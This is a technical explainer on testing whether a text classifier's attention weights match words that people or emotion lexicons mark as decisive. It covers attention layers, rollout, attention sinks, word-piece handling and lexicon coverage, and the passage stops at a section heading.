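# Measuring whether a text classifier's attention falls on the words people consider decisive

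## What the test compares

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a restaurant review. Many neural classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives every word of the text a numerical weight. Since about 2016, researchers have compared these weights with the parts of the input that people consider decisive, and some have taken close agreement as a sign that the weights explain the model's decision. For each text, the comparison needs two lists of numbers, each with one entry per word. One list contains the model's attention weights, and the other comes from human readers or from a substitute such as a dictionary of emotional words.

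### How an attention layer works

Older classifiers mostly counted words. A linear model multiplied each count by a fixed coefficient and added up the results, so anyone could look up how far the word "delicious" pushed a review towards a good rating. Neural networks don't allow such a simple lookup. They turn each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a further network, which mixes in information from the surrounding words. This produces one hidden state per word, a new vector that summarises the word in its context.

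The label belongs to the whole text, so the classifier has to merge the hidden states into a single vector. Plain averaging is the simplest way. An attention layer computes a weighted average instead, with new weights for every text. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced the layer for translation, because earlier networks squeezed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, adapted it to classifiers. For a text of n words with hidden states h₁ to hₙ, the layer takes three steps:

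1. It scores each hidden state: eᵢ = c · tanh(W hᵢ + b).
2. It applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into shares: αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).
3. It takes the weighted sum: s = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ.

Yang and colleagues liken the vector c to a query, "what is the informative word", which the layer compares with every position. A final layer then turns s into a probability for each label. (Their full model runs the procedure twice, first over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences.) Training adjusts W, b, c and the final layer's parameters only to raise the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and the training data doesn't mark which words to favour.

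The number αᵢ is the attention weight of word i. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of a text sum to 1. Suppose a classifier reads an invented ten-word review, "The soup was cold but the waiter was not rude", and gives "cold" a weight of .35 and "rude" a weight of .10. The ratio is 3.5, so the score of "cold" in step 1 exceeds that of "rude" by the natural logarithm of 3.5, about 1.25. Adding the same amount to all ten scores would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Whether a weight is high also depends on the length of the text. The average weight is .10 in a review of ten words and .01 in a review of a hundred, so a weight of .10 is average in the first and ten times the average in the second.

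### Why the weights came to count as explanations

In translation, the weights were easy to interpret. Each output word had its own set of weights over the source sentence, and Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them as an "intuitive way to inspect" which source words the network had matched to which output words. When their network translated "European Economic Area" into French, which orders the words differently, the high weights fell first on "Area", then on "Economic", then on "European", and a bilingual reader could see that this was right.

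A classifier produces a label, which has no matching word in the text, so the attention weights had to be interpreted more loosely, as importance. Yang and colleagues wrote that attention gives insight into which words contribute to the decision, and they supported this by examining the weights of single words in Yelp reviews. The weight of "good" was mostly near the bottom of the scale in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while the weight of "bad" fell. They had expected a pattern like this because "good" in an angry review often concerns a side issue or follows a "not".

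That pattern makes the weights look reasonable, but it is weaker evidence that the label depended on them. On the 2013 Yelp reviews, the same network was nearly as accurate with equal weights for all words and sentences (67.0 percent) as with learned weights (68.2 percent).

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quote an earlier paper's summary of the common view, that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and list half a dozen other works that make similar claims. They point out that this view assumes the words with high attention weights are responsible for the output, an assumption their own experiments called into question.

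The layer weights hidden states, and each word's hidden state also carries information about neighbouring words. The .10 on "rude" multiplies a vector that may already reflect the "not" before it. A coloured display of the weights, with one shade per word, does not show this.

### Two maps of one review

An attention map lists the attention weight of each word in a text. A reference map lists a 1 for each word that is supposed to matter and a 0 for every other word. For the soup review, the 1s come from a lexicon, a list of words tagged with a sentiment or with emotions. This lexicon tags "cold" and "rude" as negative. Here are both maps for the review.

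| Word | Attention map | Reference map |
|---|---|---|
| The | .02 | 0 |
| soup | .12 | 0 |
| was | .03 | 0 |
| cold | .35 | 1 |
| but | .08 | 0 |
| the | .02 | 0 |
| waiter | .10 | 0 |
| was | .03 | 0 |
| not | .15 | 0 |
| rude | .10 | 1 |

The test measures how well the high weights in the middle column match the marked words in the right-hand column. Here they match in part. "Cold" is marked and has by far the largest weight, but "rude", which is also marked, has only an average weight, the same as "waiter" and less than "soup".

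The second-largest weight, .15, is on "not", which is unmarked because the lexicon tags words one at a time and "not" has no sentiment of its own. This weight therefore lowers the agreement as much as .15 on "the" would, although a careful reader would approve of it. Without "not", the review would contain a second complaint instead of excusing the waiter, and many readers would highlight "not rude" as a unit.

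A negated sentence still contains a sentiment word, but some emotional texts contain none. The clinical vignettes in *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) convey emotion through the situation alone. The paper reports that, by one standard lexicon's count, its emotional vignettes contain fewer emotion words than the neutral texts that accompany them. A classifier that takes context into account still detected that emotion was present, though it rarely identified the right one. For texts like these, a reference map built from a lexicon has almost no 1s, or has them in the wrong places.

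### From blurred images to word lists

The test began with networks that answer questions about images. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) examined whether these networks put their attention where people look. They showed people a blurred image with a question and its answer, and asked them to rub with the mouse to sharpen only the regions another person would need to answer the question. A second group then answered the questions using only the sharpened regions. They were correct 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for the original images, so the human maps had captured nearly all the information needed to answer.

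Das and colleagues ranked the regions of each image by attention and correlated the models' rankings with human ones, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The best model reached 0.26, while maps by different people correlated at 0.62. A program that predicts where people look when they view a picture without being asked a question reached about 0.5. Much of its success came from favouring the middle of the picture, as the human maps also did. After the team removed the human maps that resembled a simple central patch, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best model's fell to 0.11. Attention can thus agree with people's for reasons unrelated to the task, and this applies to words as much as to pixels.

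Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues applied the comparison to text in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (2020). They had crowd workers judge restaurant reviews and highlight the words they based their judgement on. A reference map made this way is a human highlight map, which other authors call a human attention map or a rationale.

Highlighting takes a lot of labour. Sen and colleagues collected 15,000 maps, three for each of 5,000 reviews. Anoop, Deepak and colleagues (2022), who cite that work as an inspiration in *Readers' affect*, made their reference maps without human readers. Their classifier predicts which emotions a news item will arouse, and their reference map gives a word a 1 if it appears in an emotion lexicon or if a named-entity recogniser identifies it as part of a mention of a particular person, place, organisation or similar. Such maps take almost no labour, even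 for thousands of documents. But a lexicon entry shows only that a word has an emotional association in general, whereas a highlight shows that somebody found the word decisive in this text. Anoop and colleagues note that lexicon methods handle negation poorly, and they leave a comparison with human-made maps to future work.

Researchers still use human markings alongside the cheaper kind. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) measures how many of the most heavily weighted words in 2,446 medical reports match those that human annotators marked as evidence for a cancer's site. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, apply the comparison to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

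### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attention map offered as an explanation can be judged on both plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still gives these as the usual standards for judging explanations.

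An explanation can seem sensible to readers without correctly identifying what the model used, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the classifier learned in training that reviews mentioning soup tend to have low ratings, and it labels the soup review negative because the hidden state at "cold" contains information about the nearby "soup". The map shows .35 on "cold", which any reader would find sensible, but it is wrong about the cause. Now suppose the classifier has learned to associate waiters with complaints, and its attention falls on "waiter". The map looks odd, but it correctly shows what the model used. Classifiers do learn such associations. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) mentions argument classifiers that rely on the vocabulary of particular topics and miss the general structure of an argument.

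Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one, which describes the model's actual reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the program reached its forecast. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with none. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human markings cannot test faithfulness, because people do not know how the model reaches its output. If they did, they would not need the explanation. A faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes, which may be driven by words that no sensible reader would mark.

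On this view, agreement with a human highlight map is a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also treats it as a common proxy for plausibility and wants the two properties evaluated separately. A practical reason is that the kind of explanation that did best overall in Sun's comparison, which highlights pairs of phrases, showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and one of the standard measures of faithfulness.

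An overlap score can be taken to show whether the attention looks sensible to people, or whether the model uses the right evidence. Sen and colleagues accepted from earlier work that attention is not faithful, and asked only whether it resembles what people highlight. Anoop and colleagues also drew a conclusion about the evidence their model uses. After checking that the model predicted less well with uniform weights, they concluded from the overlap that its attention mechanism "highly relies on emotion words and named entities" to make its predictions.

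The overlap alone cannot support that second conclusion, because it is calculated without the model's output. If we replaced the soup classifier's final layer with one that ignores the weighted sum and always answers "negative", no word of the review would influence the label. Yet the ten attention weights would stay the same, and so would every score that compares them with the marks on "cold" and "rude". Learning which evidence a model uses requires changing the words or the weights and observing the effect on the output. Whether it is the right evidence depends on the marks, which leave out "not" in the soup review.

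## Getting one attention weight per word from the model

The test needs one attention weight per word. A recurrent classifier with a single attention layer produces these directly, although each weight applies to a hidden state rather than to the word itself. A transformer produces thousands of weights for even a short review, so the researcher has to choose how to reduce them to one per word, and different choices can rank the same words differently.

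### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates its hidden state at each step. If xₜ is the vector of word t, the one-directional version computes

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where f is usually an LSTM or a GRU, two standard designs that control how much of the old state survives. The attention layer then scores and weights these states in the three steps given earlier. This type of attention has the name "additive" because the version for translation adds a second vector, the query, inside the tanh of the scoring step.

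Each state depends on the one before it, so hₜ can carry information from every word up to position t. In the soup review, the state at "rude" can reflect the earlier "not", but the state at "not" cannot reflect "rude" because the network hasn't read it yet. Only the last state can reflect all ten words, so a classifier's label may depend on "cold" even when nearly all its attention is on the final word.

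A two-directional network adds a second pass from right to left and joins the two states at each position. Yang and colleagues' classifier works this way. Every state can carry information from every word, so even the state at the opening "The" may contain the complaint about the soup. The word that mattered can therefore be anywhere in the text, whereas in a one-directional network it must be at or before the attended position.

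Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, varied how far this mixing reaches. Some of their classifiers ran a bidirectional recurrent network over the text, some mixed each word with at most two neighbours on either side, and some did no mixing. An attention weight belongs to a single word's vector only when there is no mixing, so Serrano and Smith treat the weights as a ranking of the attention layer's inputs and don't assume it also ranks the words.

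Mixing can make the hidden states of a text nearly interchangeable. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the cosine similarity between each state and the average state of its text. In one-directional LSTMs, the mean ranged from .43 to .77 across their datasets. On Yelp reviews it was .53, compared with .14 for vectors with random directions. When the states are this similar, moving weight from one word to another changes the weighted sum very little.

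The same Yelp classifier gave 28.6 percent of its attention to punctuation, which made up 11.0 percent of the tokens. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the states at punctuation marks summarise the surrounding text. Their next experiment supports this, because punctuation received very little attention once they penalised similar states during training. The penalty cut the mean cosine on Yelp to .06 and lowered accuracy only from 95.6 to 95.4 percent. No reference map marks a full stop, so an unmodified LSTM that attends to one can score badly on the test even if the state there carries the information from "cold".

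Yang and colleagues' network has separate attention layers for words and sentences, so it needs one more step. Its word weights sum to 1 within each sentence, so words in short sentences tend to get larger weights. Multiplying each word's weight by its sentence's weight gives weights that sum to 1 over the whole text.

### The choices in a transformer

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special tokens such as a start token and a separator. Each of its layers contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes three vectors for every token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight from token i to token j is

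αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all tokens m. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights form a square table in which each row belongs to one query token and sums to 1.

BERT, the transformer used in many of these studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads in its basic version. The soup review has 12 tokens, including a start token and a separator, so each head produces 144 weights. The 144 heads together produce 20,736 weights, but the test needs only ten, one for each word.

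The choice of row is the easiest to justify. A standard BERT classifier computes the label from the start token's state after the last layer, so that token's row shows which states fed into the decision. Eilertsen and colleagues use this row and treat the tokens with the most attention as the model's rationale. Some researchers instead average all the rows, which measures how much attention a word receives from the whole text. This is hard to defend in the last layer, because the other rows only affect states that the classifier never uses. For the soup review, 11 of the 12 averaged rows would not have influenced the label.

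Large language models such as Llama usually have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Only the last position can attend to the entire prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it. If the prompt asks for a sentiment label, the relevant weights are in the row of the attention matrix for the position from which the model produces that label.

Choosing a head is harder because heads do different jobs. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports heads that put over half their attention on the previous token, and another that linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy. Averaging the heads mixes weights related to sentiment with weights that track grammar and word order. Picking the heads with the largest weights doesn't solve this either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*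 (2026), a review of head-removal experiments, describes prominent heads whose removal had a negligible effect and inconspicuous ones that were critical.

### Following attention down to the words

The last layer is closest to the decision, but its weights apply to states that have already passed through all the earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input tokens. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, so a token keeps part of its own content. Rollout represents this with

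A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where W is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying the A matrices of all layers, from last to first, gives each token's share in the final states.

Here is an invented transformer with two layers and one head, applied to the phrase "not rude".

| Layer and query token | To start token | To "not" | To "rude" |
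|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, start token | .40 | .30 | .30 |
| Layer 1, "not" | .10 | .70 | .20 |
| Layer 1, "rude" | .10 | .80 | .10 |
| Layer 2, start token | .20 | .20 | .60 |

The last layer alone gives "rude" three times the weight of "not". For rollout, we first add the residual connection, which changes the last row to .60, .10 and .30. We then multiply each of these shares by the adjusted layer 1 weight to the word in question:

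- "not": .60 × .15 + .10 × .85 + .30 × .40 = .295
- "rude": .60 × .15 + .10 × .10 + .30 × .55 = .265

"Not" now ranks above "rude" because the state at "rude" put most of its layer 1 attention on "not". If a sentiment lexicon marks only "rude", that word ranks first in the last-layer map but second in the rollout map.

Whether rollout is the better choice depends on the task. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, then replaced each input token in turn and recorded the change in the predicted probability. These probability changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with last-layer attention and 0.71 with rollout. For a sentiment classifier, they instead measured how sensitive the output was to small changes in each word's vector, and both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13).

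On movie reviews, last-layer attention matches human highlights better than rollout does. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), which trains a small network to turn attention into human-like highlights, also tested these two methods. It took each method's three highest-ranked words per review and computed F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the method selected. Last-layer attention scored .327, rollout .133 and random selection .258. On hate speech the two methods were nearly level, at .362 and .356. So rollout can be much better at locating the words a model depends on and much worse at matching the words people mark. If a study reports only one of the two maps, readers can't tell how much the choice of method mattered.

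Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, developed a similar method, layer-wise attention tracing. Their transformer has six layers of eight heads and ends in an attention layer like that of a recurrent classifier. Tracing starts with an attention score of 1 and divides it among the positions according to the final layer's weights. Each position then passes its score down:

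Aᵢ (lower layer) = Σⱼ αⱼᵢ Aⱼ (upper layer)

At the bottom layer, the method adds up each word's scores from all heads. By design, it leaves out the residual connections and the feed-forward layers, which transform each state separately between attention steps. It also links heads by number, from head 4 in one layer to head 4 in the next, although the network mixes the outputs of all heads in between. "Head 4" in the results is therefore a chain of six heads, one from each layer, and their shared number has no special meaning.

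Wu and colleagues checked the traced scores against a lexicon of nearly 14,000 words, each rated for pleasantness by about 20 volunteers on a scale from 1 to 9. They expected a U-shape, with high attention for both very unpleasant and very pleasant words. They found one in movie reviews and in spoken life stories (p < .001 for both). A gradient-based measure of importance showed no clear U-shape.

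But the effect is weak. The reported t statistics, 7.04 for the reviews (2,335 words) and 6.21 for the stories (660 words), imply that the curvature explains about 2 and 6 percent of the variation that a straight line leaves unexplained. Wu and colleagues also averaged each word's score over all its occurrences, so their result concerns the vocabulary as a whole. The attention map for a single review could still differ widely from the lexicon's marks.

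### How many heads favour sentiment words

Razova, Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov (2021), in *Does BERT look at sentiment lexicon?*, trained RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, on three collections: news quotations, tweets about banks and posts from the social network VKontakte. They examined the 12 heads of the last layer individually, averaging the attention each word received over all rows. Their lexicon consisted of the 2,313 words that appear in at least four of nine Russian sentiment dictionaries.

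For each head, the study asks whether the weights of sentiment words differ from those of neutral words by more than chance. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random set of neutral words, as large as the set of sentiment words, and keep the remaining neutral words as a reference group.
2. Sort the attention weights of each group into 100 intervals between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), from the reference group (p) to the sentiment words (q), and again to the random neutral words. It is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.
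4. Repeat this for ten random draws and compare the two sets of distances with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean consistently to one side.

Razova and colleagues conclude that, on average, three quarters of the heads give more attention to sentiment words than to neutral ones. They tested each of the 12 heads on three collections with three word sets (positive, negative and both together), and 81 of the 108 comparisons showed this pattern. With both together, 28 of 36 did. Head 7 showed it in all nine of its comparisons.

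The fraction is a poor measure of how large the preference is. The ten draws vary only the neutral words and reuse the same sentiment words and texts, so a tiny but stable difference can pass the test, and more draws would make passing easier without adding any data. A large divergence also doesn't show which group has the higher weights. The study determines this by comparing averages, but it describes them once as averages of the distances and once as averages of the attention weights, and only averages of the weights would show which group gets more attention. Text length could also cause the difference, because weights are higher in short texts, and pooling texts of different lengths would favour sentiment words if they are more common in the short ones.

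One of the study's examples also shows that the predicted label may not match the word with the most attention. In a VKontakte post, the word for "cool" received the most attention (.42), but RuBERT labelled the post neutral when the correct label was positive.

### Tokens that absorb attention

Much of a transformer's attention goes to tokens that are not words in the text. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to the separator token. This token occurs twice in a typical passage of 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it about 1/64 of the attention. They also found that changing the attention to the separator hardly affected the output, and they suggest that heads attend to it when their function does not apply. For example, the head for direct objects attends mostly to the separator when the query token is not a noun.

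*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of such tokens, called attention sinks. A common explanation is that softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. In BERT-type models the sinks are mainly the start token and the separator. In large language models they are mainly the first token, but also full stops and line breaks.

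Under a causal mask, every later token can attend to the first token, but the first token receives no information from them (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 percent of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) fell on the start token for a typical prompt. The start token's average weight was at least .8 in 78 percent of that model's heads, compared with 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter version. In one head of Gemma 7B, the start token also had the smallest value vector, so a large weight on it added little to the output.

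The researcher should delete these tokens from the map but leave them in the input. Barbero and colleagues trained small language models with the start token always in first place. When they left it out of the input, the attention sink vanished and the prediction error (loss) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without a start token, the sink formed on whatever token came first. If a review opens with "Terrible", such a model may attend to that word only because of its position. Putting the instruction before the review avoids this.

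A fixed list of tokens to delete will not suit every model, so it makes sense to compute the average weight of each token type before deciding what to delete. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the main sinks in one translation model are language tags and punctuation, wherever they occur. Su and colleagues describe newer language models with built-in remedies, such as a learned bias in GPT-OSS that absorbs surplus attention. Deletion may also discard useful information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites researchers who recently argued that the sink encodes information about the whole input and shapes the output.

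After deletion, dividing the remaining weights by their total makes them sum to 1 again. This leaves the ranking within one map unchanged, but the order of steps matters when averaging heads. Suppose head A gives .90 to special tokens, .08 to "cold" and .01 to "waiter", while head B gives .10, .20 and .30. If we average first, "waiter" ranks above "cold", .155 to .14. If we delete and renormalise within each head first, "cold" ranks above "waiter", .51 to .22. Averaging first is the better default, because renormalising first counts head A as much as head B even though head A put only .10 of its attention on words.

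Padding causes a different error. Programs process texts in batches and fill out the shorter ones with empty tokens, which normally have zero attention. If these tokens stay in the list, they count as unmarked words that rank below every real word. In the soup review, "rude" has more attention than five of the eight unmarked words. With 40 padding tokens left in, it has more attention than 45 of 48.

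Methods for large language models now often combine attention with other quantities. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) use the last position's row of the attention matrix in Llama and Mistral models. They multiply each token's attention by its value vector and by the gradient of the predicted word's score, which measures how strongly the attention output affects that prediction. They also replace the softmax weights with a softer version, because the originals concentrate on too few tokens. The result may well be more informative, but it is no longer a map of attention weights, and researchers who score it should report the difference.

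### Joining word pieces

Tokenisers split many rarer words into pieces, while lexicons and human readers mark whole words. Clark and colleagues add up the attention that goes to a word's pieces and average the attention that comes from them, so that the attention from each word still sums to 1. Razova and colleagues follow the same rule. Mihaila gives a word its pieces' highest score. A third option is to use only the first piece, as *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) does for word vectors.

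Adding the weights of a word's pieces favours words with many pieces. A word whose three pieces have weights of .09, .08 and .07 gets .24 by the sum and .09 by the maximum, so it ranks above a one-piece word with .14 if the weights are summed and below it if the maximum is used. In RuBERT's misclassified post, the tokeniser had split the word for "cool" into four pieces, so its total of .42 is about .11 per piece. The noun after it was a single piece with .24 and would have ranked first if the weights had been averaged.

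Summing the weights of a word's pieces is the natural choice if the result should remain a share of the model's attention. But if the tokeniser tends to split marked words into more pieces than unmarked ones, part of the agreement comes from the tokeniser. Repeating the comparison with the maximum instead of the sum, or only on words the tokeniser left whole, shows how large that part is.

### Fixing the choices before scoring

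With 144 heads, several ways of combining layers and at least three rules for word pieces, some combination will agree well with almost any reference map. A random ranking of the ten words in the soup review puts "cold" and "rude" in the top two once in 45 tries on average. If each head's ranking were random and independent, the probability that at least one head would do this is 24 percent with 12 heads and 96 percent with 144. Averaging over thousands of reviews reduces the best head's advantage, but the highest of many noisy scores is still above their true average.

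The researcher should therefore write down the whole procedure before computing any score. For a BERT-type classifier, a reasonable default is to take the start token's row in the last layer, average it over heads, delete special tokens, add up the weights of each word's pieces and renormalise. The procedure should also cover punctuation, because deleting tokens that are never marked can raise the score if they hold much of the attention. If the question concerns a single head, the researcher should choose it on one set of texts, score it on another, and report the scores of all the other heads alongside it.

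## Marking the words that ought to matter

When a lexicon and a named-entity recogniser replace human readers, the reference map depends heavily on the choice of lexicon. On the same news dataset, one lexicon covers a tenth of the vocabulary and another covers four fifths.

### From a headline to ones and zeros

SemEval-2007 is a public collection of news headlines that six readers rated for emotion. It includes the headline "Serbia rejects United Nation's Kosovo plan". Building a reference map for it takes four steps:

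1. Run the recogniser on the original text. Recognisers use capital letters and punctuation as clues, so this step comes before any cleaning. Here it should return "Serbia", "United Nation's" and "Kosovo".
2. Normalise the text: put it in lower case, strip the punctuation and, if the lexicon lists base forms, reduce each word to its base form or lemma, so that "rejects" becomes "reject".
3. Look up each word in the lexicon. Suppose it contains "reject" but not "plan".
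4. Write a 1 for every word that is in the lexicon or belongs to a name, and a 0 for every other word.

The map is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, and four of the five marks fall on names. Anoop and colleagues use this either-or rule with the recogniser from spaCy, a widely used language-processing software library.

The lookup has to use the same word forms as the lexicon. A list of lemmas contains "reject" but not "rejects", while other lists include inflected forms such as "tragedies", which a lemmatiser would change to "tragedy". Trying the original form first and then the lemma catches both. Some lexicons also store the part of speech, which separates the adjective "mean" from the verb but makes the map depend on a tagger.

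Stop words are very common words, such as "the" and "was", that many programs delete at the start. For this test, keeping them in the text and giving them a 0 is better. In the soup review from the first section, a typical stop list would remove "the", "was", "but" and "not", leaving only "soup", "cold", "waiter" and "rude". The share of marked words would rise from 20 to 50 percent, and the comparison would omit the .15 of attention on "not".

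Names often span several words, and marking every word of "University of the Philippines" gives a 1 to "of" and "the". Treating the name as one unit avoids this, but the researcher then has to sum or average its attention weights, as with word pieces. Lexicons can contain phrases too, so *EmoWordNet* (Badaro, Jundi and colleagues, 2018) also looks up sequences of up to three words. The researcher must also choose which entity types to mark, because spaCy's standard English models tag dates, sums of money and plain numbers as well as names, and marking every type would give "Friday" the same 1 as "Kosovo".

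### How the lexicons came about

There are two main ways to make an emotion lexicon. One is to ask people about words, which is slow and produces short lists. The other is to compute associations between words and emotions from texts that already have emotion labels, which produces long lists with more errors.

Mohammad and Turney (2011), in *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, took the first route by having crowd workers link English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. According to *"splink" is happy and "phrouth" is scary* (2022), which collected similar judgements for invented words, the lexicon's creators recommend asking whether a word is associated with an emotion, which gave more consistent answers than asking whether it evokes the emotion. But a classifier of readers' emotions predicts what a text evokes, and a word can be associated with sadness without making readers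 sad.

The NRC Affect Intensity Lexicon also records how strongly a word is associated with an emotion. For *Word Affect Intensities*, Mohammad (2017) asked workers which of four words was associated with the most anger, for example, and which with the least. Each word went through 32 such judgements. Its score is the share of times it was chosen as the most angry minus the share as the least, rescaled to between 0 and 1. "Outraged" scores .964 for anger and "suspicious" .484. When Mohammad split the judgements into random halves, the scores from the two halves correlated above .9.

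This comparison included only words that were already linked to the emotion in the older NRC lexicon or that occurred unusually often in tweets with hashtags such as #angry. This keeps out most ordinary words. *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (2019) reports 4,192 distinct words in the resulting list.

DepecheMood took the second route, and nobody judged its words one by one. The news site Rappler had a widget called the Mood Meter, on which readers could click how a story made them feel: afraid, amused, angry, annoyed, happy, inspired, sad or "don't care". Staiano and Guerini (2014), in *DepecheMood*, passed these votes on to the words of each article:

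score(w, e) = Σ f(w, d) · v(d, e)

The sum runs over all articles d. The factor f(w, d) is word w's share of the article's words, and v(d, e) is the share of the article's votes that went to emotion e. Staiano and Guerini then corrected for the popularity of "happy" and rescaled each word's eight scores to sum to 1.

Suppose "waiter" makes up 1 percent of each of two articles. Readers voted the first 80 percent angry and 20 percent sad, and the second 70 percent happy and 30 percent angry. Without the correction for popular emotions, the sums are .011 for angry, .007 for happy and .002 for sad, which rescale to .55, .35 and .10. "Waiter" then enters the emotion lexicon with anger as its main emotion because of the articles it appeared in.

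Every word's eight scores sum to 1, so a word with no emotional leaning would score .125 on each emotion rather than zero. A lookup that checks only whether a word is present would still mark it.

*DepecheMood++* (Araque, Gatti and colleagues, 2018) repeated the procedure with 53,226 Rappler articles. One version of its lexicon uses unlemmatised words and has about 165,000 entries, or 37,000 without words that occur fewer than ten times. The original lexicon kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that also appear in WordNet, a large dictionary database. The 2018 paper describes no such filter for the unlemmatised version and no removal of stop words, so that version may well contain "the" and the names of politicians.

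A study that uses DepecheMood++ should therefore name the version. The Python library textacy, which can look words up in the lexicon, defaults to lemmas with parts of speech and a minimum frequency of 3. Anoop and colleagues don't state which version they used.

EmoWordNet extends the original DepecheMood from about 37,800 to 67,738 terms by copying scores to synonyms in WordNet. Words that are synonyms in one sense can differ in others, so a copied score may be wrong. Badaro and colleagues show how "soldering" gets its scores from "bonding", since both can mean joining metal. The Rappler votes behind the scores for "bonding" may have come from stories about families.

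### Why the widest coverage makes the weakest test

Anoop and colleagues measured the lexicon coverage of three datasets. Two of them, REN-10k and RENh-4k, are their own collections of Rappler news and contain 27,749 and 13,260 distinct words. The third, SemEval-2007, contains 3,286.

| Lexicon | Origin of the entries | REN-10k | RENh-4k | SemEval-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepecheMood++ | Votes on articles, passed on to their words | 80.26% | 88.11% | 94.69% |
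| EmoWordNet | DepecheMood scores, copied to synonyms | 53.03% | 67.13% | 86.50% |
| NRC Affect Intensity | People's rankings of preselected words | 9.66% | 13.67% | 20.28% |

They chose the first two lexicons for their test because those had better coverage. That is a sensible criterion for predicting a headline's emotion, since a word without a score contributes nothing. But a reference map has to separate the words that matter from the rest, and a lexicon that contains nearly every word can't do this.

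On SemEval-2007, DepecheMood++ leaves about 174 distinct words unmarked. If these occurred as often as the average word, they would account for about 340 of the 6,364 words in the dataset. Even if each of those 340 were in a different headline, about 900 of the 1,246 headlines would have every word marked 1, so attention in them couldn't fall on a wrong word. The true number of such headlines is probably higher, because words missing from a large lexicon tend to be rare, and because the recogniser then marks some of them as names.

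Any words that remain unmarked are those that were too rare in Rappler's articles, which has little to do with emotion. A classifier that attends to "soup" and "waiter" would therefore agree with the map about as well as one that attends to "cold" and "rude", and finding that attention falls on "emotion words" would be weak evidence that the classifier attends to emotion.

A short lexicon has the opposite problem of marking too few words. NRC Affect Intensity has 4,192 words, so it could cover at most 15 percent of REN-10k's vocabulary. SemEval headlines have about five words each after cleaning. If each word had a 20 percent chance of being in the lexicon, about a third of the headlines would contain no emotion word, and the researcher would have to leave them out or rely on names alone. This loss is easy to see and report, and the words the lexicon does mark are at least ones that people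 connected with an emotion.

Coverage figures also depend on the counting method. Badaro and colleagues report 68.6 percent for EmoWordNet on the SemEval headlines, after lemmatising them and keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Anoop and colleagues report 86.50 percent for the same lexicon. The base rate is more useful to report. It is the share of all the running words in a text, including names and every repetition of a word, that are marked. Neither of the two figures measures this.

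### Marking fewer words

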